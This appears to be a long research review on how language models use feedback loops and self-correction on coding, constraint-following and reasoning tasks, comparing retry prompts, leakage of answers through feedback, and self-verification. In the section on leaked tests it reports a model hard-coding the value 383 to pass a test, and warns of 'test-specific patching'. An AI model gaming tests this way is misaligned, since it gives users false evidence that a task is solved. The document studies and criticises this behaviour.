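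Some MBPP problems have requirements that are impossible to guess from the prompt. *MHPP* (2024) analyzes GPT-4's errors on the set. One problem asks for a function that finds lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and the reference solution returns the text "Found a match!" or "Not matched!". In another problem, the tests misspell the name of the function. Even a skilled programmer couldn't reliably solve these in round 0, but a single error message could be enough.

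Clearer problem descriptions can help without a feedback loop. Austin and colleagues edited part of MBPP by hand, and the share of problems their largest model solved rose from 63% to 79% on a set of 100. Some edits also changed the tests, so clearer wording may not explain the whole gain.

Missing information might also partly explain why retries in Arimbur's results added 16 to 30 points on MBPP but only 5 to 17 on HumanEval. Arimbur suggests that MBPP left more room for improvement and that its shorter problems are easier to repair. The first prompt contained only a signature and a description, so it usually included example inputs and outputs for HumanEval but not for MBPP, which keeps its examples in the tests. In *PanGu-Coder* (2022), adding tests to the prompt substantially raised pass rates on MBPP but not on HumanEval. If the error messages quoted the failed tests, Arimbur's models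 got those examples one round later. Arimbur used the hand-edited version of MBPP, which should make the effect smaller. Running the loop again with the tests in the first prompt would show how much of the difference remains.

### Input formats and stray text

Arimbur also ran the loop on 50 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of them in round 0 and eight (16%) after retries. Arimbur attributes the initial failures to the problems' difficulty and their format, which requires a program to read from standard input and print its answer.

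Difficulty alone can't be the reason, because Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model on the other two sets, solved 10% of the problems on its first attempt. Arimbur's standard system prompt told models to "complete the given function". If the LiveCodeBench runs used it too, it steered them toward the wrong kind of program. Rerunning Flash with a sentence about the format added to the first prompt would show how many of the eight problems it could have solved without feedback.

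Faults in the software around the model can have the same effect, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text got mixed into its code. Qwen3 32B allows a direct comparison, since its reasoning mode can be on or off:

| Reasoning mode | Round 0 | After four retries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 87.8% | 92.7% | 4.9 points |
| On | 75.0% | 89.0% | 14.0 points |

With reasoning on, the gain nearly tripled, but the final result got worse. Long reasoning traces ended up in the extracted code and caused syntax errors, and the retries fixed some of these. The 18 problems that remained unsolved all failed because of interface errors or persistent extraction errors. A better extraction script would probably have raised the round 0 result and removed most of the apparent repairs.

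### Better instructions in the retry prompt

The retry prompt can also contain better general instructions than the first prompt. Arimbur tested three retry prompts on HumanEval, with up to two retries. The minimal prompt gave the error and asked for a corrected function. The second asked the model to explain the bug in a sentence or two before fixing it. The third asked for chain-of-thought reasoning about what the error showed, what caused it and how to fix it. Each cell gives the acceptance rate in round 0 and after two retries.

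| Model | Minimal | Explain, then fix | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9% → 75.6% | 65.9% → 76.2% | 65.9% → 77.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% → 87.8% | 82.9% → 93.9% | 84.1% → 96.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 78.0% → 87.2% | 79.3% → 89.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% → 91.5% | 88.4% → 94.5% | 89.6% → 97.0% |

The wording of the retry prompt can't affect round 0, so any differences there are noise. For Llama 3.3 70B, these differences amount to five problems, and the chain-of-thought run happened to start highest. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model repaired 20 problems, nine more than with the minimal prompt in the same experiment (11) and seven more than in Arimbur's main run (13). For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage in this experiment is only three problems, which could easily be chance.

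The benefit for the larger models is probably real, but it may not come from better use of the error message. The first prompt told the models to return only code, with "no explanations", so the chain-of-thought retry prompt was the first to ask them to work through the problem before answering. A fair comparison would allow the same reasoning in round 0. Even without feedback, a general instruction can make a large difference, as one added sentence did in Li and Li's experiment with Lean proofs.

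### What only a failed run can reveal

Whether a gain counts as correction depends on what the feedback contains:

| Information in the feedback | Example for `second_largest` | Could it go in the first prompt? | Is the gain correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted requirement | "Count repeated values once" | Yes | No, the task became clearer |
| A fact about the failed run | "Your function returned 9" | No, the program didn't exist yet | Yes, if the model uses it |
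| A leaked answer | "Remove duplicates, then sort" | Only by giving away the solution | No, someone else solved the problem |

Real diagnostics often mix information that was available before the first attempt with information that depends on it. In "Input `[4, 9, 9]`, expected 4, got 9", the input and the expected value existed before the model wrote anything, and only "got 9" depends on the failed program. Kamoi and colleagues consider feedback from running code fair because there is no easy way to use a code interpreter to improve the first attempt directly. This reasoning holds for the observed value, but the same message often includes an expected value that the first prompt could have contained.

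The OpenCodeInterpreter version that includes tests in the first prompt largely removes this advantage. Its 4.6% gain at the first retry is therefore a better estimate of what running the code adds, although it still includes the effect of a second attempt.

Feedback can be informative without supplying a missing requirement or leaking an answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to judge competition programs. Arbiter receives only the problem statement and the program, without the official tests or a reference solution. It writes and runs its own tests, then returns a verdict, an explanation and, for most suspected faults, code that generates an input on which the program should fail.

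Deng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. With Arbiter's feedback, the model's expected score was 385.46 points, above the gold medal threshold. With feedback from the official judging system, which usually returns only a verdict or a score, its expected score was 334.6, below the threshold. Both loops could make up to 50 official submissions per problem. Arbiter worked from the same problem statement as the generator, so missing requirements probably don't explain the difference. But Arbiter is a second trained model that does a lot of extra computation, which the submission limit doesn't account for.

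### Leaked answers and leaked tests

Feedback can leak the answer if its writer has seen the solution. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this helps. Their 33-billion-parameter model received up to two rounds of feedback, either from running the code or from GPT-4. In the last row, GPT-4 could also see the correct solution.

| Feedback | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 78.7% |
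| Results of running the code | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| Comments from GPT-4 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Comments from GPT-4 with the solution in view | 92.7% | 90.5% |

Access to the solution added 4.3 points on HumanEval and 3.0 on MBPP. Zheng and colleagues reasonably treat the last row as an estimate of the model's best possible performance. The row above it may also involve some leakage. GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.4% of HumanEval by itself in one attempt, so a GPT-4 model's comments on a weaker model's program may often contain its own solution.

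Researchers have several ways to check whether feedback leaks the answer. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a filter that masks any part of the feedback that reveals the correct answer. In *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), GPT-4o writes feedback by comparing a program with the reference code, and the researchers count how often the feedback mentions that code. They also showed models the reference code, which raised pass rates from 46–51% to 80–98%. The written feedback helped much less, so they conclude that it is unlikely to copy the code directly. These checks can catch copying but can miss a paraphrase such as "Remove duplicates, then sort", which gives away the solution to `second_largest` without quoting any code.

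*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) controls how much a hint reveals, using six levels that range from only a symptom to a direction for the implementation. A feedback model receives the failed hidden tests and the correct program, but the model under test receives only the hint. If the model under test still fails, the next hint can reveal more, so the benchmark measures how much help each model needs.

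But even a shallow hint can supply a missing requirement. The example for the second level is "This failure occurs when the input contains duplicate values." For `second_largest`, that nearly gives the rule missing from the description.

Leaked tests cause a different problem, because a model can write a program that passes the tests without solving the task. Austin and colleagues asked a model to write a program that recognizes Woodall numbers, a particular sequence of integers, and included three tests in the prompt. Only one test used a Woodall number, 383, so the model wrote a program that checked whether the input was 383. They found this kind of cheating rare, but a loop that quotes another failed test each round gives the model more cases to hard-code. Le and colleagues warn that revealing hidden failures turns repair into "test-specific patching".

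The usual safeguard is to use visible tests for feedback and hidden tests for the final score, as *MURPHY* (2025) does. Showing tests isn't always a leak, however. *CHORD* (2026) puts the MBPP tests in the prompt because they are part of the task's specification. That makes sense given how incomplete MBPP's descriptions are, but passing those tests is then weaker evidence that the program is correct.

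### When nobody knows what to state

A good objection to the complete-first-prompt test is that it relies on hindsight. People often discover a requirement only when they see an output that violates it. A specification may also have hundreds of rules, and a verifier can pick out the one the output broke. A feedback loop is useful in both situations, even if the model never diagnoses an error.

A model can also fail to use information that is already in the first prompt. Austin and colleagues asked people to help their model with 50 MBPP problems by writing one-sentence hints. The share solved rose from 30% to 55% after one hint and to over 65% after four. One problem asked for the most common words in a dictionary, and its tests implied that the function should return only the top four, in descending order. The model did not infer this rule from the tests, but it solved the problem after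 a person stated the rule in plain words.

This is a sound argument for using loops, but meeting a requirement that was added after the first prompt still isn't a correction. Kamoi and colleagues similarly distinguish between comparing a loop's final results with those of other methods, which is fair even if the first prompt was weak, and showing that the model improves on its best first attempt, which a loop with a weak first prompt can't do.

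Each requirement revealed late also uses up a round, and the model may stick too closely to the failed output that remains in the prompt. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), coding tasks that expanded over several turns had consistently lower success rates than single-turn versions, even when the agent received feedback from the correct tests.

Whether to move a requirement into the first prompt depends mostly on how often it recurs. A function name is different for every task, so it has to come from whoever wrote the tests. A rule about reading from standard input applies to a whole set of problems, so once the loop has revealed it, adding it to the first prompt can save a round on every later task where the model would otherwise break it.

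## How well do models act on feedback that is correct and complete?

The strongest models of 2026 act on correct and complete feedback almost perfectly when the task is to make a text follow explicit rules. Many smaller models fail most of the time, often because they return a draft that the verifier has already rejected.

An ordinary loop can fail because the diagnostic is wrong or incomplete, or because the generator doesn't act on it correctly. If the verifier reports every violation correctly, the same rules decide success, and the task has a solution, then any remaining failure is due to the generator.

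*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* tests this with three kinds of constraints:

- Exact length: the text must have a set number of words, between 10 and 500, and include three to five required words or phrases.
- Lexical: certain words must appear, stand at given positions or end given sentences, in some tasks with a set number of words or sentences.
- Compositional: the text must have a set number of sentences, and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

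The first prompt contained the full task. After each failure, the model received its whole draft and a list of all violations. For a length task, the list gave the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. Nineteen models attempted 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions per task. The table shows percentage success rates for ten of the models in round 0 and after the last revision.

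| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 |
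| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 → 30.0 | 24.6 → 40.2 | 75.0 → 97.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 → 29.6 | 27.9 → 34.2 | 61.0 → 74.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 → 15.6 | 28.3 → 43.3 | 40.6 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 |

Averaged over the three kinds of task, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The length tasks are the best test of revision because every model failed more than 92% of them at first. The study did not include fresh resampling, but the round 0 pass rates limit what resampling could have achieved. A model that passes 5.2% of tasks per attempt would pass at most 1 − 0.948⁹ ≈ 38% in nine independent attempts, and fewer if some tasks are harder than others. With feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 99.6%, and even Llama 3.1 8B, whose limit was 27%, passed 79.4%. But five of the six Qwen3 models finished below their limits, so their gains are not evidence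 that they used the feedback.

GPT-5.6 Sol's conditional acceptance rate on these tasks also rose, from 29% in round 1 to 45%, 58% and 75% in the next three rounds. As with GPT-5's package repairs, this is probably because each revision started from a draft closer to the target.

Final success rates can be misleading about how well models revise when the models start from different levels. Llama 3.1 70B finished 45 points ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus on length tasks but 22 points behind on lexical ones. On the lexical tasks, the two models revised about equally well, each repairing about a third of its initial failures, but Llama had started 31 points behind.

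### The same draft and a different request

A model could also do well in the loop because its first drafts are easy to repair. To check this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and three similar or larger models the same drafts on 240 length tasks. Each cell gives the final success rate in percent.

| Other model | Llama's draft, revised by Llama | Llama's draft, revised by the other model | Other model's draft, revised by Llama | Other model's draft, revised by itself |
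|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2 | 17.1 | 84.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2 | 33.8 | 81.2 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2 | 12.9 | 85.4 | 8.3 |

Llama led by at least 42 points in every comparison, so its lead comes from revision. It did slightly better with other models' drafts than with its own, but those differences could be due to chance.

Another experiment tested single revisions of a fixed draft. The researchers changed only the target length and the matching feedback, with requests ranging from 50 words fewer to 50 words more. If the edits follow the request, then the model must be using the feedback.

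When asked to add or remove a given number of words, Llama 3.1 8B changed the word count in the right direction 90% of the time. Qwen3 8B did so 47% of the time and left the count unchanged in half of all cases. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every tested request between removing 10 words and adding 20. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked to shorten a text and add too few when asked to lengthen it.

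A simple classifier could tell with 88% accuracy, from Qwen3 8B's internal activations, whether a draft was too long or too short, so the information had evidently reached the model. This isn't surprising, because the feedback contained the answer, but it suggests that the difficulty was in using the information to edit the draft.

A model can make good single edits and still fail in a loop. Gemma 2 9B's median edits were fairly close to the requested changes in both directions, yet it completed only 30% of the length tasks. These tasks allow no error, and individual edits can miss by several words even when the median is right. The measured curves also predicted edits in full loops poorly. For six of nine models, predicting no change in word count came closer to the real edits than the model's own curve did.

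### Returning to a rejected draft

Exact repeats of earlier drafts appeared in 85% of failed runs on length tasks, 79% on lexical tasks and 90% on compositional tasks. About half of the failed runs on length and lexical tasks, and 71% on compositional tasks, ended with three identical drafts in a row.

Repetition was much rarer in the strongest models. In the first four revisions of length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated an earlier draft about 1% of the time and Claude Opus 5 about 2%, compared with 67% for Qwen3 14B. But some weak models, such as Granite 3.3 8B, often failed without repeating a draft, so repetition only partly explains the failures.

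Repeated drafts are a warning sign. Among length tasks still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of later success were about 95% lower for runs in which every draft was a repeat than for runs with no repeats, after adjusting for the draft's distance from the target and other differences. If half of the runs with no repeats later succeeded, about 4% of the all-repeat runs would. Extra rounds helped little. Of 144 failed runs continued for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, and ten of those were by Llama 3.1 8B.

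Deleting the conversation history made models much more likely to write a new draft, but most runs still failed. The researchers tested this on length tasks when a model had repeated a draft at the third revision or later. One copy of the run kept the full history, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. Deletion raised the chance of a new draft at the next revision by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose from 9 to 18 of 83 runs for Llama, which could be chance, and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM.

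In tests with three other models on lexical and compositional tasks, deletion changed the chance of a new draft by −61 to +36 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Final success barely changed in most cases.

Part of the reason is that when a model returns its first draft unchanged at the first revision, deleting the history recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. This happened in 209 runs, and the model returned the same draft again in 199 of them.

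### Small agents and failed tool calls

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether models repeat a failed output because of the output or because of the error message. The experiment used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, as agents that call tools such as a calendar or a contact list. Each test inserted a faulty call and its error message into the conversation, then measured how likely the model was to write the same call next.

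After the failure, the average probability of the faulty call among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. At temperature zero, the models generated the exact faulty call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

Let C be the conversation before the call, N the conversation with the call and a neutral reply, and F the conversation with the call and its error message. The change in the log-probability of repeating the call is then

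log P(call | F) − log P(call | C) = [log P(call | N) − log P(call | C)] + [log P(call | F) − log P(call | N)].

The first bracket is the effect of having the call in the prompt, and the second is the effect of the error message. For the largest model, these effects were 11.67 and 2.24, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely. When the models repaired Python programs, the error message made a repeat slightly less likely, but the program's text had a far larger effect. Overall, the text of the failed action accounted for 83% of the increase.

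This explains why only some remedies worked. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase, but telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not help. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a deterministic model writes the same call when it receives the same prompt.

Models varied widely around the 19% average. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases, and the other three in 3% or fewer. Gumaan created the faulty calls by altering correct ones, so they weren't the models' own mistakes. Within each family the effect was weaker in larger models, but Gumaan warns against extending this trend to models far outside the tested range.

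### Lists of unmet criteria

Feedback can also be nearly complete on open-ended tasks if a checklist defines success. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, and each problem has about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 judged every answer, and an answer passed only if it met all the criteria. Models had five turns, with either no feedback or a list of the criteria they had failed.

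| Model | First answer | No feedback, turn 5 | Failed criteria listed, turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 94.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 76.4% | 87.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 64.8% | 73.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 43.2% | 59.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 15.9% | 21.2% | 30.1% |

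None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points without feedback. With it, most large models gained more than 50.

Unlike the first prompt, the list also showed how the answer would be scored. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving two models the whole checklist without marking which criteria they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then passed 70.7% of problems at turn 2, close to its 76.4% with the list of failed criteria. Llama 3.1 70B passed 45.0%, slightly more than with the list of failed criteria. So nearly all of the improvement at turn 2 could have come from learning the criteria.

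Listing the failed criteria made a larger difference in later turns. At turn 5, Gemini passed 75.8% with the plain checklist and 94.7% with the failed criteria listed. For Llama, the figures were 48.2% and 69.7%. But Claude Opus 4.1's 98.4% mainly shows that it could make specified changes.

In another test, the feedback covered only half of the criteria. Models mostly fixed the problems in that half and struggled with the rest, so complete feedback matters even for models that follow it well.

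### Correct hints on difficult questions

Using a hint to solve a mathematics problem is harder than meeting a word count when told how many words to remove, because the model still has mathematics to do. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this harder case in *Feedback Friction* with five models, the strongest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer, the full solution where one existed, and all earlier attempts. A filter masked the final answer. The answering model could try again up to ten times with the whole history in its prompt.

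Detailed feedback clearly helped. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, which was 26.7 points more than when the feedback only marked the answer wrong. But accuracy leveled off below what a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. The best models finished 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME, or only about five to seven problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

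OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that remained in runs by the two versions of Claude 3.7. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the feedback | Ask it | It answered that it understood more than 95% of the time, then often failed to apply the feedback |
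| Its samples vary too little | Raise the temperature each round | Little improvement |
| It returns to rejected answers | Draw 25 answers and discard earlier wrong ones | Clear improvement, but still below the attainable level |
| The topic is too familiar | Compare popular and obscure subjects | No consistent pattern |
| The problem needs many steps | Compare problems by number of steps | Almost no correlation |
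| Certain questions are stubborn | Compare failures across models | Little overlap |
| The model is too confident | Measure how much 50 sampled answers vary | Models improved least where their answers varied least |

The result for confidence is less informative than it looks because the 50 answers came from prompts that already contained the feedback. If a model gives the same wrong answer almost every time after reading a correction, its low variation and its failure to change are largely the same finding.

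Models also repeated themselves on multiple-choice questions, often returning to the same one or two options after feedback had marked them wrong. With four options, a model that ruled out each rejected answer would find the right one by the fourth attempt.

Other failures may reflect a lack of ability. No model exceeded 20% on a task that applied the rules of hexadecimal multiplication to ordinary numbers, even after ten rounds of detailed hints. Jiang and colleagues describe such results as resistance to feedback, but their experiment can't fully distinguish a model that ignores a correct hint from one that can't complete the remaining steps.

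### What the strongest models still get wrong

The limit has nearly disappeared for rules as explicit as a word count. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 failed at most about 1% of tasks in each category. Their prompts still contained the rejected drafts, so anchoring doesn't prevent a strong model from correcting its own text when the feedback is exact. The shortfall on hard reasoning may have shrunk too, but the models tested in *Feedback Friction* are too old to show whether it has.

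In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 frontier models feedback after each failed attempt on tasks in coding, medicine and other fields. Some models still resubmitted the same answer, and others fixed only some of the reported problems. Some revisions fixed every reported problem but failed because they broke a requirement that the previous version had met.

Feedback can also widen the differences between strong models. On 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, a harder relative of HumanEval, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart after five independent attempts. When the models saw details of the failed tests after each attempt, the gap was 51.7 points. On AdvancedIF, which tests how well models follow complex instructions, feedback instead narrowed the gap among seven models from 33.3 points to 6.7. Models may differ on tasks like these mostly in how well they notice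 what an instruction requires, and feedback can supply the requirements they miss.

A model's success on its first attempt is a poor guide to how well it will use feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) paired 13 open models as students and teachers, and found that the choice of student explained more of the improvement than the choice of teacher. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of the smaller Gemma4-31B on three of four sets of problems, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead.

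The best way to choose a model for a feedback loop is to test candidates with feedback. Yen and colleagues simulated this choice on HumanEval Pro with ten trial problems. The models that did best in five independent attempts later solved an average of 70.8% of new problems with feedback. When the trial instead allowed three attempts with feedback, the chosen models solved an average of 96.8%, and the trial cost about a fifth less.

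## What happens when a model judges its own answers?

When the same model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, accuracy rises only if the revisions correct more answers than they make wrong. With models from 2023, revision usually lowered accuracy. Newer models often improve their answers this way, with large gains on tasks that have explicit rules to check against and little or no gain on most others.

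Researchers call a model's review of its own answers, without outside feedback, intrinsic self-correction. The review adds no new evidence, such as test results showing what a program did when it ran, because the model has only the task description and the program, both of which it already had. Suppose the generator happens to write `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]` in round 0, which handles repeated values as the hidden tests require. During the review, it may remove `set` so that a repeated value counts twice. The task description doesn't specify how to count repeated values, so rereading it won't help.

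Reviewing its own answer gives a model more computation, which may be enough to catch an arithmetic error or a broken rule. But the model can also reject a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one. A reliable verifier avoids this risk because it accepts the correct answer, which ends the loop.

### Repairing and spoiling

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the loop with two rates. Let c be the chance that a right answer is still right after a revision, and r the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If a share A of the answers is right before a round, the share afterward is

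A′ = cA + r(1 − A).

Accuracy stops changing when A′ equals A, which happens at

A* = r / (1 − c + r).

Each round multiplies the distance from A* by c − r, so after t rounds

A(t) = A* − (c − r)ᵗ × (A* − A(0)).

One more round helps only if the repaired answers outnumber the spoiled ones, that is, if r(1 − A) is greater than (1 − c)A. Rearranged, the condition is

r / (1 − c) > A / (1 − A).

Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and keeps 95% of its right answers in each round. In the first round, out of 100 answers, 4 of the 80 right ones become wrong. If the model corrects 10% of its wrong answers (r = 0.10), it fixes 2 of the 20, and accuracy falls to 78%. If r is 0.30, it fixes 6, and accuracy rises to 82%.

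| Rounds of revision | r = 0.10 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.10, right answers protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 85.7% | 100% |

In the last column, someone compares each answer with the true one and stops the revisions as soon as they match, which sets c to 1. The model is no better at correcting itself than in the r = 0.10 column, but its accuracy now climbs toward 100%.

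The condition gets harder to meet as accuracy rises. At 80% accuracy, r must be more than 4 times 1 − c, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times 1 − c. A model that is right 95% of the time and corrects 30% of its errors will lose accuracy if it changes more than 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones.

The limit doesn't depend on how accurate the first answers are. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3 8B sets of first answers that ranged from all wrong to all correct. Accuracy converged to the same value each time, so even the all-correct set got worse.

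### Do the rates stay constant?

The formula for later rounds assumes that c and r never change. Yang and colleagues measured both in a single round, predicted the next few, and found that the predictions closely followed the real curves over five rounds. For Llama 3 8B, they also measured both rates in each round and found them nearly constant. Their set-up makes this more likely because the model sees only its latest answer, so every round uses the same kind of prompt, unlike in a loop that keeps the whole conversation.

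Differences between questions are another reason to expect drift. The model tends to repair the easiest errors first, so r should fall from round to round, as conditional acceptance rates do when easy tasks leave the pool. Fragile right answers also tend to go wrong early, which raises c.

The results that Huang and colleagues published in 2023 allow a rough test of whether the rates are constant. If they are, each change in accuracy should equal the previous change multiplied by c − r. The results cover GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

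| Model and questions | Change in round 1 | Change in round 2 | Constant rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | −4.0 points | −2.5 points | c = 0.94, r = 0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | −18.5 points | −7.0 points | c = 0.58, r = 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | −37.7 points | +3.7 points | c = 0.36, r = 0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | −3.5 points | +2.0 points | None |

The fits for GPT-4 and Llama 2 are plausible, but they are weak support for the formula because two adjustable rates can match many pairs of changes. No constant rates reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's fall and recovery, but the recovery is only four questions out of 200. The GPT-3.5 figures fit only if the model was more likely to end up right when it started from a wrong answer than from a right one. That could happen if the review prompt mostly pushes the model to switch options, as Huang and colleagues suspect. The formula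 is probably good enough for deciding whether to run one more round, but I wouldn't trust it to predict a limit many rounds away.

### Stopping at the true answer

Early work on self-correction reported large gains on reasoning tasks. Huang and colleagues showed that some of these gains depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. They had each model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again with access to the review, for up to two rounds. One of their question sets, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining several facts.

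| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, no access to true answers | With true-answer stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

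Every model's accuracy rose when the correct answer was used to decide when to stop revising, and fell otherwise. Random guessing could produce most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, so a model told that its answer is wrong can guess among the other four, and then among the remaining three. Two rounds of such guessing would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

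The wording of the review prompt strongly affected how much accuracy fell. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2's accuracy dropped from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on which of three prompts it received.

Having several copies of a model criticize one another didn't solve the problem either. Without a verifier, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

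In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues similarly found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks. They noted exceptions for tasks with unusually favorable properties, such as answers that split into separately checkable parts. Some researchers now report results with true-answer verification separately, as Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) do in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*.

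### GPT-4 as its own verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, replaced GPT-4's judgment with a sound verifier, meaning one that never makes a mistake, and compared the results. They used three kinds of problem:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph coloring, it colors a set of points so that no two connected points share a color.
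- In planning, it finds a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and objects renamed to hide what they mean.

Each loop ran for at most 15 rounds on 100 problems of each type. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
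| GPT-4 judges and criticizes itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, pass or fail only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error named | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors named | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Fresh resampling, 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Fresh resampling, 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Fresh resampling also used the sound verifier to recognize a correct answer. Self-criticism did worse than a single answer on everything except Blocksworld.

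Most of the damage comes from the model rejecting correct answers. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings (96%) and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans (97%). A loop with such a verifier discards nearly every correct answer and runs until it times out. The false rejection rate was much lower on the Game of 24 (21%) and on Blocksworld (15%), where self-criticism helped.

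When GPT-4 rejected an answer, it often cited a fault that didn't exist, typically a connection between two points of the same color. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equaled 24 and still marked it wrong.

Compared with a bare verdict, naming errors changed the result by no more than four points in three of the four columns, which supports Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that detailed feedback made very little difference. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, well above the rate for even 25 fresh attempts. The message identified the first move that broke a rule, which may be more useful for repairing a plan than learning that an expression equals 18.

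When GPT-4 was also asked to reason step by step before giving its verdict, false rejections on the Game of 24 fell from 21% to 4%, and the full loop's accuracy rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with a sound verifier. But verification took 17 times as many output tokens. Graph coloring didn't improve, because GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct colorings.

### Checking a plan move by move

A more exact checking procedure made self-criticism work much better on planning. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro each puzzle's formal rules and a procedure for checking a plan. For every move, the model had to look up the required conditions, check whether they held, and write out the new state. If it rejected the plan, it tried again with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt.

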